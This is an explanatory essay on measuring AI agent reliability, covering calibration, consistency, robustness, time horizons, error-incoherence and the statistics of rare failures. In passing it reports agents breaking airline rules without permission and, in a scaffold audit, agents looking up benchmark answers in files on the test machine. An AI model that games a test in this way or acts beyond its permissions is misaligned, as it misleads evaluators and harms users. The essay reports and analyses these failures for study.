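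An agent can be perfectly calibrated and still give its user no help in finding its mistakes. If it solves 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence on each, its average confidence is exactly right, but the user can't tell from the scores which tasks to check. Discrimination measures how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. It is the fraction of all pairs of one successful and one failed task in which the agent was more confident about the success. An agent whose confidence is random scores about 0.5.

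Calibration improved more clearly than almost anything else in the study. On GAIA it rose from 0.38 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.88 for GPT-5.5, and the rise on τ-bench was even larger. Early models often expressed high confidence in tasks they had failed. Recent models do this less, especially Anthropic's. This partly addresses the worry raised by Zhou and colleagues, since a newer model that answers wrongly may at least express more realistic confidence in its answers.

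Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models are worse than older ones. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.73 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.76. The most accurate of the 15 agents solved 79.2% of the GAIA tasks but had the lowest discrimination, 0.57, so its confidence was little better than chance at separating the tasks it failed from those it solved. If people checked the fifth of its answers with the lowest confidence, they would catch few more errors than if they checked a random fifth.

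Rabanser and colleagues think the difference between the benchmarks may come from the tasks. An airline customer who doesn't get the right flight may complain during the conversation, so the agent has a clue that something went wrong. A web page with outdated information gives no such clue.

### Robustness and rule-breaking

The study measures robustness by dividing an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its normal accuracy and capping the result at 1. Most agents scored close to 1 when tools failed or data changed format, so there was little room for improvement. The fault test may have been mild, though. Each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault, but in the published pseudocode, the test program itself then retries the call up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries would fail about 10% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so only about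 2% of calls would fail for good.

Agents differed much more in how well they handled rewording. Most of the recent models lost little accuracy on τ-bench when a customer typed carelessly, but some lost a lot on GAIA, perhaps because an agent that slightly misreads a question may start a different web search and never return to the right one. The newest models generally did modestly better than their predecessors.

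Because the robustness score is a ratio, it leaves out the benefit of higher general accuracy, which Miller and colleagues would have counted. On GAIA, GPT-5.2 kept 73% of its normal accuracy when the instructions were reworded, and GPT-5.5 kept 91%. In absolute terms, accuracy on the reworded instructions rose from about 24% to about 57%. Most of this improvement comes from higher general accuracy, and the rest from lower sensitivity to wording.

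Rule compliance rose sharply on τ-bench, where an agent could break a rule by changing a booking without permission or failing to verify a customer's identity. Claude 3 Haiku broke no rules in only 36% of its runs, compared with 94% for GPT-5.5. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation across all models. On GAIA, nearly every agent already had almost perfect compliance, so there was little room for improvement.

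### Overall reliability

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers measure predictability with the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result, and so combines calibration and discrimination. They report safety separately so that a good average can't hide rare catastrophic harm.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The first version of the study, which covered 14 models, reached much the same conclusion, and *New Paper*, a post by team members in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, called the gains "modest". The final version added newer models, including GPT-5.5, and again found that accuracy had risen much faster than reliability.

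How slow the improvement in reliability looks depends partly on how it is measured. Claude 3 Haiku had a reliability of 0.70 on τ-bench but an accuracy of only 20.5%, so its accuracy had far more room to rise. It may be fairer to compare how much of the gap to a perfect score later models have closed. GPT-5.5 closes 63% of Claude 3 Haiku's reliability gap on τ-bench and 74% of its accuracy gap. On GAIA, it closes only about a third of the reliability gap and 57% of the accuracy gap. Reliability still lags behind accuracy, but only by a fairly small amount on τ-bench. This comparison uses only two of the 15 models, and Claude 3 Haiku was a small model even when it was new, so the comparison probably overstates what progress alone achieved.

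The tracker also reports that GPT-5.5 was no more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor. This seems inconsistent with the rise from 0.72 to 0.79 in the table, unless the tracker is comparing it with the study's second version of GPT-5.2, which reasons more before acting. Most of the rise comes from robustness, especially the fault test, on which GPT-5.2 had done unusually badly. Consistency and predictability each rose by only about 0.02, while accuracy nearly doubled.

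### How far the results can be trusted

Two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and agents can rank very differently on them. GPT-5.5 ranks second of the 15 agents for overall reliability on τ-bench but eighth on GAIA. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey that adopts the study's four dimensions, warns that rankings can also change with task difficulty and the choice of judge. It recommends a statistical analysis that separates an agent's general quality from its fit with particular tasks. For agents that change things in the world, it also argues for measuring whether people can undo an agent's mistakes and keep control of it, neither of which the Princeton score includes.

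The τ-bench results are based on few runs. The percentages for all three models in the table are consistent with 78 runs per model, which suggests that the tracker used three runs of each of the 26 tasks rather than the planned five. GPT-5.5's compliance score is slightly lower than GPT-5.2's, but if each model had 78 runs, GPT-5.5 broke a rule in only one more run than GPT-5.2.

The researchers used only one scaffold for each benchmark. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools and feeds back the results, and a different one might retry failed steps or check answers before submitting them. The scores measure a model and its scaffold together, so an engineer could in principle improve reliability without changing the model. An audit of the GAIA scaffold found that a missing software component had caused agents to fail every task that involved a certain kind of spreadsheet.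 It also found that agents could sometimes look up the answers in a file on the test machine or on websites that hosted copies of the benchmark. The team fixed these problems for the final version, but similar ones could affect any test that lets agents browse the web.

GPT-4o, a language model older than most of the models it assessed, judged compliance. It may miss violations or flag harmless actions, and Rabanser and colleagues have not yet checked its decisions against those of human judges. Where they could, they also set temperature, a parameter that controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero. Agents in real products may use a higher temperature, so they could be less consistent than the study suggests.

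### Does reliability need perfect accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that separate reliability tests are unnecessary because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable (their Objection 1). This is close to the argument that ordinary progress will make AI systems robust. They accept that an agent with 100% accuracy is consistent, since it always succeeds, and that it can be perfectly calibrated by always claiming to be certain. But they reply that this is true only at perfect accuracy. Current agents are far from that on realistic tasks, and researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve. Two agents with the same imperfect accuracy may fail in very different ways.

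Two agents with similar accuracy on GAIA differed in robustness, which their accuracy scores alone would not have shown. GPT-5.2 solved 33.2% of tasks and the other agent solved 34.4%. GPT-5.2 lost 27% of its accuracy when the researchers reworded the instructions and 38% when they introduced faults, while the other agent lost none in either case.

However, an agent doesn't have to be as close to perfect as the reply implies. Agents that nearly always succeed are guaranteed a high consistency score, just as agents that nearly always fail are. Outcome consistency can't be below 0.64 at 90% accuracy, 0.81 at 95%, or 0.96 at 99%. Calibration behaves similarly, because an agent that always claims certainty and succeeds 99% of the time is overconfident by only one percentage point. On a fixed set of tasks, high enough accuracy does produce both consistency and calibration, and the improvement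 is gradual.

Accuracy gives no such guarantee for the other measures. An agent could solve 99 of 100 tasks in their original wording and far fewer when a customer words them differently. It could also be equally confident about its 99 successes and its one failure, so nobody could tell which answer to check. The reply is right about these properties, and higher accuracy on the original tasks isn't enough to establish them.

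Safety depends on how much harm these failures do, and that harm can fall long before the failures disappear. Suppose an agent handles a thousand refunds a day and each error costs $50. At 90% accuracy it loses $5,000 a day. At 99% it loses $500, even if it can't tell which refunds it got wrong. If its accuracy stayed at 90% but it discriminated well enough to flag nine out of ten of its errors for a human to correct, the company would also lose $500 a day, plus the cost of the human's time. Accuracy and discrimination can partly substitute for each other, so an agent may become much safer even if only one of them improves.

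The τ-bench data include a reduction of this kind. The study estimates risk by multiplying the chance that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the violation, where a medium violation counts as 0.5 and a severe one as 1. The estimate fell by more than 90%, from about 0.45 for Claude 3 Haiku (0.64 × 0.70) to about 0.04 for GPT-5.5 (0.06 × 0.60), although GPT-5.5 still failed a fifth of its tasks. Nearly all of the reduction came from fewer violations, as their average severity fell only slightly. The estimate did not fall further between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, despite a large rise in accuracy.

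The benefit of higher accuracy also depends on how people respond to it. If the airline gives its 99% accurate agent ten times as many refunds to handle, the daily loss returns to $5,000. If it stops checking the agent's work because errors have become rare, mistakes that an employee would have caught will reach customers. Rabanser and colleagues similarly distinguish between agents that assist people and agents that act alone. A coding assistant that is right 90% of the time can be very useful to a programmer who reviews its work, but the same success rate may be unacceptable if nobody reviews the code.

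The uneven improvement suggests that general ability is not the only cause. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately trained their models for calibration and compliance, but the companies do not publish enough about their training to confirm it. Such training could still count as ordinary progress, because an airline has a commercial reason to want an agent that refunds the right amount. Inconsistency is harder for customers to notice, since most make a request only once. Standard benchmarks usually report one accuracy figure from a single run, so a developer competing on those figures has little to gain from making a model consistent across runs.

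## Do longer and harder tasks cancel the gains?

An agent that makes fewer mistakes per action can still make more in total if it takes more actions. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time. It will finish a ten-step job without an error 99% of the time, but a 1,000-step job only about 37% of the time (0.999^1000). If a later model makes a tenth as many errors per action, but people have it take a hundred times as many actions, it will make ten times as many errors.

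By the same formula, raising the success rate per step from 99.9% to 99.99% raises the chance of an error-free 1,000-step job from 37% to 90%. It also lets the agent attempt jobs ten times as long with the same chance of success. Longer tasks cancel the gains only if they lengthen faster than the error rate per step falls.

These calculations assume that errors are independent and that nothing corrects them. An agent that errs on one step in a thousand but repairs nine out of ten of its errors makes one lasting error per 10,000 steps, so it too completes the 1,000-step job 90% of the time. Errors may also cluster. If an agent gets 1% of steps wrong in one job out of ten and makes no errors in the others, it still gets 99.9% of steps right on average, but it completes about 90% of the jobs.

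Agents seem to have become better at recovering from mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues, compared failed runs by a version of GPT-4 with those by a newer model. The newer model was much more likely to adapt after a mistake instead of repeating the failed action. Agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information. Recovery also depends on whether the mistake can be undone. A programming agent can rewrite code that fails a test, but it may not be able to recall a payment.

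### Time horizons and half-lives

Kwa and his co-authors worked at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR has skilled people attempt a set of software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from task length, measured by the time people took. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours.

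The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of these curves. He supposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, measured in the time a human would need. The 50% horizon is then a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

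If *T* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is 0.5 raised to the power *t*/*T*. The horizon for a success rate *p* is therefore *T* × ln *p* / ln 0.5. This gives 0.32*T* at 80% success, 0.0145*T* at 99% and about 0.0014*T* at 99.9%. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would succeed 99.9% of the time only on tasks that take a person less than a minute.

Under this model, the outlook is better for any *fixed* task. Each time the 50% horizon doubles, the failure rate on a short task roughly halves. Ord calculated that if the horizon doubles every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach a given length about four years after the 50% horizon did, and the 99.9% horizon about six years after. With a doubling every four months, the delays would be about two and three years. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon had doubled about as fast as the 50% horizon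 (every 204 days, compared with every 207), which fits the model.

The model predicts 80% horizons less accurately for more recent AI models. The table uses METR's original set of tasks. tdo (2025) relayed the figures for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform*, on an online forum.

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
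| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon (the length of task an agent completes half the time) grew nearly fivefold, while the 80% horizon less than doubled. On these figures, agents became able to sometimes complete much longer tasks, but not dependably.

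Part of this gap may come from how METR fitted its curves. In a single-author preprint, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) refitted the original data and got steeper curves for o3 and GPT-5. By Zhao's formula, these imply ratios of 0.27 and 0.29, much closer to Ord's 0.32, though Zhao's curve for Claude Opus 4.5 still implies a ratio below 0.25. METR also announced in March 2026 that it had corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a statistical penalty that can flatten a fitted curve and so exaggerate the distance between the two horizons. The figures in the table predate this correction.

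### Does the risk of failure fall as a task goes on?

In February 2026, an analysis by Gus Hamilton persuaded Ord to drop his assumption of a constant failure rate. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter for whether the failure rate rises or falls during a task. A value of 1 means a constant rate, and a lower value means a falling one. His estimates clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, and his estimate for humans was about 0.37. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord concluded that agents do better than his old model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, but worse on shorter ones.

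With a value of 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 falls from 93 minutes to 44, which is closer to the measured 27. The predicted 99% horizon falls much further, from about four minutes to about 15 seconds. Hamilton also found that METR's own type of curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. Ord therefore regards 99% horizons as "deeply uncertain", although much useful work requires that level of reliability.

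An agent's failure rate can appear to fall over longer tasks even if the agent never becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task. This can happen when some tasks are harder than others. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour for some agent, and the other half have a half-life of 16 hours. The agent would complete 45% of four-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour tasks. A single constant rate matched to the four-hour result would predict only 20% for the eight-hour tasks. The rate appears to fall, though it is constant within every task, because almost all of the agent's successes on long tasks come from the easier kind. A real fall within tasks would be good news about long tasks, since an agent that had got through the early stages would be less likely to fail later.

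Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and real tasks do differ in this way. According to METR's regularly updated page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Zhao proves that a falling failure rate can't be distinguished from a mixture of tasks using METR's curves alone, and uses repeated runs to help tell the two apart. If the failure rate within a task is constant, the chance of succeeding twice on a one-hour task equals the chance of succeeding once on a two-hour version of it. This holds for every task, so it also holds for any mixture of tasks. Doubling the number of runs that must all succeed should therefore lower the success rate as much as doubling the task length. If the failure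 rate falls during a task, doubling the number of runs should lower the success rate at least as much as doubling the length.

In METR's data, succeeding twice on a task was only as hard for a typical leading model as succeeding once on a task 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría's calculation that the horizon for succeeding four times out of four was about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. A constant failure rate would have made it four times shorter.

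This suggests that the failure rate does not fall, and may even rise, as it would if early mistakes made later ones more likely. Another explanation is that a task's difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a person needs to do it. Researchers would have to run agents on shorter and longer versions of the same task to distinguish these explanations. The result also depends on which tasks are included. In METR's enlarged set of tasks, none of the ten leading models showed it clearly once Zhao excluded tasks whose human times were estimated rather than measured. The analysis also assumes that runs of the same task are independent and that the distribution of task difficulty doesn't change with length, and the data can't confirm either assumption.

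In either case, multiplying a success rate by itself 1,000 times poorly describes how current agents fail. Failure depends largely on whether the agent can do the task at all. For the third of tasks that GPT-5 always failed, executing each step more carefully might make no difference.

### Horizons beyond 16 hours

The newest models are the hardest to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported METR's estimate of about 12 hours for the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly every task in the test. METR (2026) had just enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of the 228 took people eight hours or longer. When METR added results for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours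 were unreliable with those tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November 2026, gives results from a set of much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, says that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

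Even a 50% horizon of a 40-hour working week is weak evidence of dependable performance. The corresponding 99% horizon would be about 35 minutes under Ord's constant failure rate, or about two minutes under a Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 0.6. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the estimate. It expects the trend at higher success rates to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, but it has not measured this.

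Tasks can also be harder without being longer. Most of METR's earlier tasks had answers that a program could check, but the new set includes work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises two of these tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers can train a model on millions of problems when a program marks the answers, but such training is much harder when experts disagree or when it takes months to learn whether a decision was right. Agents may therefore learn to carry out week-long plans before they learn to judge whether a plan is good.

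### The Hot Mess paper

A success rate doesn't distinguish an agent that repeats the same mistake from one that makes a different mistake on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied this difference in *The Hot Mess of AI*. The title refers to co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's theory that more intelligent entities behave less coherently, in ways that no single goal describes well.

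They divided each model's error into squared bias and variance. Bias is the error in a model's average answer over many attempts at the same question, and variance measures how much its answers differ from that average. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out.

For example, suppose an airline owes a customer $100 and an agent calculates the refund many times. The agent's average answer is $70, so its squared bias is 30², or 900. If its variance is 100, its total error is 1,000, and its error-incoherence, the share of that error due to variance, is 10%. A newer agent has an average answer of $95 and a variance of 75, so its squared bias is 25, its total error is 100, and its error-incoherence is 75%. The newer agent has a tenth of the total error and a lower variance, but it is more "incoherent"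 because its bias fell faster than its variance.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, questions about safety, and real programming problems where unit tests checked whether the code worked. They collected at least 30 samples per question. For the science and general knowledge questions, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so the variance there reflects sensitivity to the prompt as well as chance.

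#### Longer reasoning

Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the rise. To control for this, the researchers split attempts at the same question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, though about as accurate. On programming problems, attempts with more actions showed the same pattern.

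This doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes inconsistency, because a model may reason for longer on attempts where it happens to be confused. Giving models a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. If length itself were the problem, a larger budget should have made the models less consistent.

#### Larger models

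Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors than smaller ones at every level of difficulty, and their accuracy improved fastest on the hardest questions. As the models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, but error-incoherence stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the researchers describe this trend as noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate for all groups of questions, but variance fell much more slowly for the hard ones.

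The researchers saw a clearer effect in an artificial task. They trained small models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models came closer to that point, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance. In this toy setting, at least, the models learned the right goal faster than they learned to pursue it reliably. People who expect skill to improve on its own would predict the opposite. However, the goal was unusually easy to learn because the training data contained only one goal, perfectly specified.

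#### What error-incoherence measures

The results for larger models are compatible with steady progress on long tasks, because an agent can complete more of them while its remaining failures become less predictable. Hägele and colleagues themselves cite *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), by Akshit Sinha and colleagues, as evidence that more capable models get better at long tasks. For a user who wants fewer wrong refunds, total error matters more than the share that comes from inconsistency.

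Inconsistency is also different from lack of skill. A model that has learned something false about a medicine may give the same dangerous advice every time. This is a competence failure, but the method counts it as bias. Two models may both lack the information to answer a question, but one that picks at random will have high variance, while one that always picks option A will have high bias. Variance doesn't rule out a bad goal either, because an agent may pursue the same goal in different ways each time.

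The choice of tasks limits what the paper can show about goals. Hägele and colleagues measured bias only on tasks with a clear target, and they believe that training had not given the models a seriously wrong objective for any of them. Where the training objective is wrong, they expect the resulting bias to dominate as other errors disappear. Their prediction that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal therefore depends on developers specifying goals well. It also extrapolates from models much weaker than the best ones available by late 2026.

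Averaging can remove much of the inconsistency, but it does not remove bias. In one experiment, researchers averaged o4-mini's answers over *E* separate attempts at each science question. Variance fell in proportion to 1/*E*, while bias stayed the same. If the newer refund agent averaged 32 independent calculations, its variance would fall from 75 to about 2.3, and its total error from 100 to about 27. Nearly all of the remaining error would be bias.

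An airline can do this before it pays a refund, and has a commercial reason to if it saves more than the extra computation costs. But an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file usually can't go back and try again 31 times. Hägele and colleagues point out that errors accumulate over a series of such actions unless something corrects them.

### What people do with better agents

An airline that has a more accurate agent handle ten times as many refunds may lose as much money to errors as before. People also tend to give better systems longer tasks and less supervision. If a company always chooses tasks at its agent's 50% horizon, the agent will fail half the time however fast it improves. The failures will also become larger, because an agent that goes wrong during a week's work has many more opportunities to do damage before anyone looks than one that goes wrong during a ten-minute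 task.

OpenAI's use of its own agents shows how quickly delegation can grow. The company's figures appear in a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Between March and the autumn of 2026, the share of research tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Over the same period, the agents' daily working time per researcher grew elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days.

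Total failures can rise during a period of rapid improvement. On the shorter tasks, the failure rate fell from 77% to 54%. If those rates applied to all the agents' work and the two sets of figures covered the same period, the amount of failed work per researcher would have grown about eightfold, and the amount of successful work by an even larger factor. Most of these failures probably did no harm beyond wasting computation, and a researcher may have completed the task afterwards.

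Each agent also got less supervision. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16. Someone who divides an eight-hour day equally among 16 agents has half an hour for each.

Delegation also makes progress harder to measure. The commentator Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he points out that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. The reason could be that skill on tidy test problems carries over poorly to messy ones, or that researchers gave better agents harder tasks, which would hold down the success rate even as the agents improved. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed what they delegate in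 this way. In both cases the agents fail often at the work people give them, so the reason makes little difference to the company's exposure to mistakes.

This need not lead to more harm. A company that bears the full cost of failed work has a reason to stop delegating when mistakes on the next task would cost more than the labour saved. It could also use some of the gains from a better agent to pay for extra checks. As with rare disasters, it has less reason to do either when other people bear part of the loss.

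## Can rare catastrophic errors be found before they happen?

Developers usually learn about an error after it has happened to someone. A fault that causes one failure in every *N* uses takes about *N* uses to appear, so the rarest faults go undetected longest. If an AI agent pays a million invoices a day, a one-in-a-million billing error will turn up about once a day, and the developer can fix it after a few wrong payments. When a single failure would be catastrophic, developers need to find the fault, or at least estimate how likely a failure is, before the first one happens.

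### The rule of three

The simplest method is to run the system many times and count the failures. Suppose it fails with probability *p* on each run, independently of the other runs. The chance that it passes *n* runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Even a poor system can pass a short test by luck, so the tester looks for the value of *p* at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

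Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* clean runs, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. A thousand clean runs support a claim of less than one failure in 333. Supporting a claim of less than one in a million takes three million runs with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one failure.

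The test runs have to take place under the conditions of actual use. If a tester gives an agent the same thousand requests 3,000 times each, the three million runs cover only a thousand situations. Someone also has to recognise a failure when it occurs. And if the developer replaces the model halfway through, the earlier runs were, strictly speaking, tests of a different system.

### Test miles for driverless cars

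Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for RAND, an American research organisation. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would therefore have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

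Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer, because the tester has to tell two low rates apart. If driverless cars caused 20% fewer deaths, the fleet would need about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years of driving, to have an 80% chance of proving it. For a 5% improvement, the distance rises to 215 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury, which the fleet could drive within months, would be enough to show that the cars were no worse than people on that measure.

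Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had nearly covered the 275 million miles by the middle of 2026. It reports 271.3 million driverless miles, with 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than its benchmark for human drivers. IIHS, the research institute of the American car insurers, studied 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. This is good evidence that ordinary progress makes systems safer, at least for harms common enough to count.

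But Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately, as Clubic also notes. It added about 50 million miles in the latest quarter, and at that pace 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years. Waymo also drove these miles in commercial service, so the public bore the risk while it gathered evidence. That may be acceptable for a car, which can kill only a few people at a time. Even this kind of learning depends on good records, and in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), the president of IIHS warns that the present system for collecting crash data isn't good enough to monitor a large-scale expansion.

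### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation has a much stricter target. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, quote a requirement for civil airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 820 years for the same fleet.

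Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli worked through a similar case at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed, and 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years to produce one failure.

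Testing still takes too long even when programmers fix the bugs they find. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.08% after the sixth. They extrapolated this trend and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target. The last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because programmers tend to find and remove the most frequent faults first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. In data from one control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Mistakes do get corrected, as claimed in the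 argument, but frequent mistakes tend to be corrected before rare ones, even when the rare ones are more severe.

A clean record also justifies less confidence than people might expect. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who knows only that a program has run for *t* hours without failing. On their analysis, this observer should give only even odds that it will run for another *t* hours without failing. If an observer is confident after 1,000 clean hours that the program will run for a million more, nearly all of that confidence must be based on something other than that record.

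### Evidence other than testing

That confidence can have a sound basis. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a reliability researcher objected that Kalra and Paddock treat a car as if nothing were known about it except its mileage. Nobody would develop an autonomous car without taking many precautions first, so a more realistic calculation would estimate how much the test miles add to the confidence that those precautions already justify.

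Aircraft engineers rely on evidence of this kind. Littlewood and Strigini describe how they keep critical designs simple and change as little as possible from one trusted generation to the next. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that designers have to plan for reliability analysis from the start, because it is feasible only when a small number of components interact in simple ways. A large language model has billions of interacting parameters, and its successor may behave quite differently, so the reliability of earlier models gives developers little confidence in a new one.

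Engineers also use redundancy, in which several separately written programs vote on each output. Suppose three programs each fail on one input in a thousand. If their failures were independent, all three would fail together only once in a billion inputs. But suppose all the failures fall on the hardest 1% of inputs, where each program fails a tenth of the time. Each still fails once in a thousand inputs overall, but all three fail together once in 100,000, which is 10,000 times as often. Experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite found that separately written programs do share failures, though voting still helps. AI models trained on similar data could share even more failures.

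Some systems are easier to test than the flight controller Butler and Finelli assume, which receives ten inputs a second. If a system with the same target received only one input a day, and a computer could test each input in a tenth of a second, the million years of testing would fall to 1.3 years. Developers can run thousands of copies of a language model at once, so three million trials of a short task are practical. Three million week-long projects would take too long, and someone would still have to judge the results. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues from his work at a British defence laboratory that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

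### What a firm will pay to prevent

Even when developers know how to prevent an error, they may not find it worth the money. A firm that cares only about profit will keep reducing errors until the next reduction would cost more than it saves the firm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm can halve the rate of any kind of error by spending another $1 million a year. It will do so as long as each halving saves it more than $1 million a year, so it will stop once its own expected loss from that kind of error is $2 million a year or less.

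In the table, the firm pays for all the harm from wrong refunds but only a quarter of the harm its product does to outsiders. The disaster described earlier has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening each year and would cause a $1 trillion loss, of which the firm can pay at most $10 billion.

| Error | Expected harm per year | Firm's expected loss | Halvings the firm buys | Harm that remains | Halvings worth buying for everyone |
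|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds | $64m | $64m | 5 | $2m | 5 |
| Harm to outsiders | $64m | $16m | 3 | $8m | 5 |
| Rare disaster | $100m | $1m | 0 | $100m | 6 |

The firm in this model does enough to prevent wrong refunds, too little to prevent harm to outsiders, and nothing to prevent the disaster, even though the disaster has the largest expected cost. The model exaggerates this neglect because real firms also worry about their reputation, and the people who run them don't want to cause disasters. But it may also understate the neglect, because it assumes that the firm knows how often each kind of error happens, and a firm that has never seen a disaster may put the chance of one at zero.

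Defenders of the argument can reply that liability, insurance and regulation give firms the missing incentive, as they do in aviation. In the model, a law requiring the firm to compensate outsiders in full would raise the number of halvings in the second row to five. Liability alone wouldn't change the third row, because the firm already stands to lose everything it has. Compulsory insurance for the whole loss could change it, if the insurer lowered the premium each time the firm reduced the risk.

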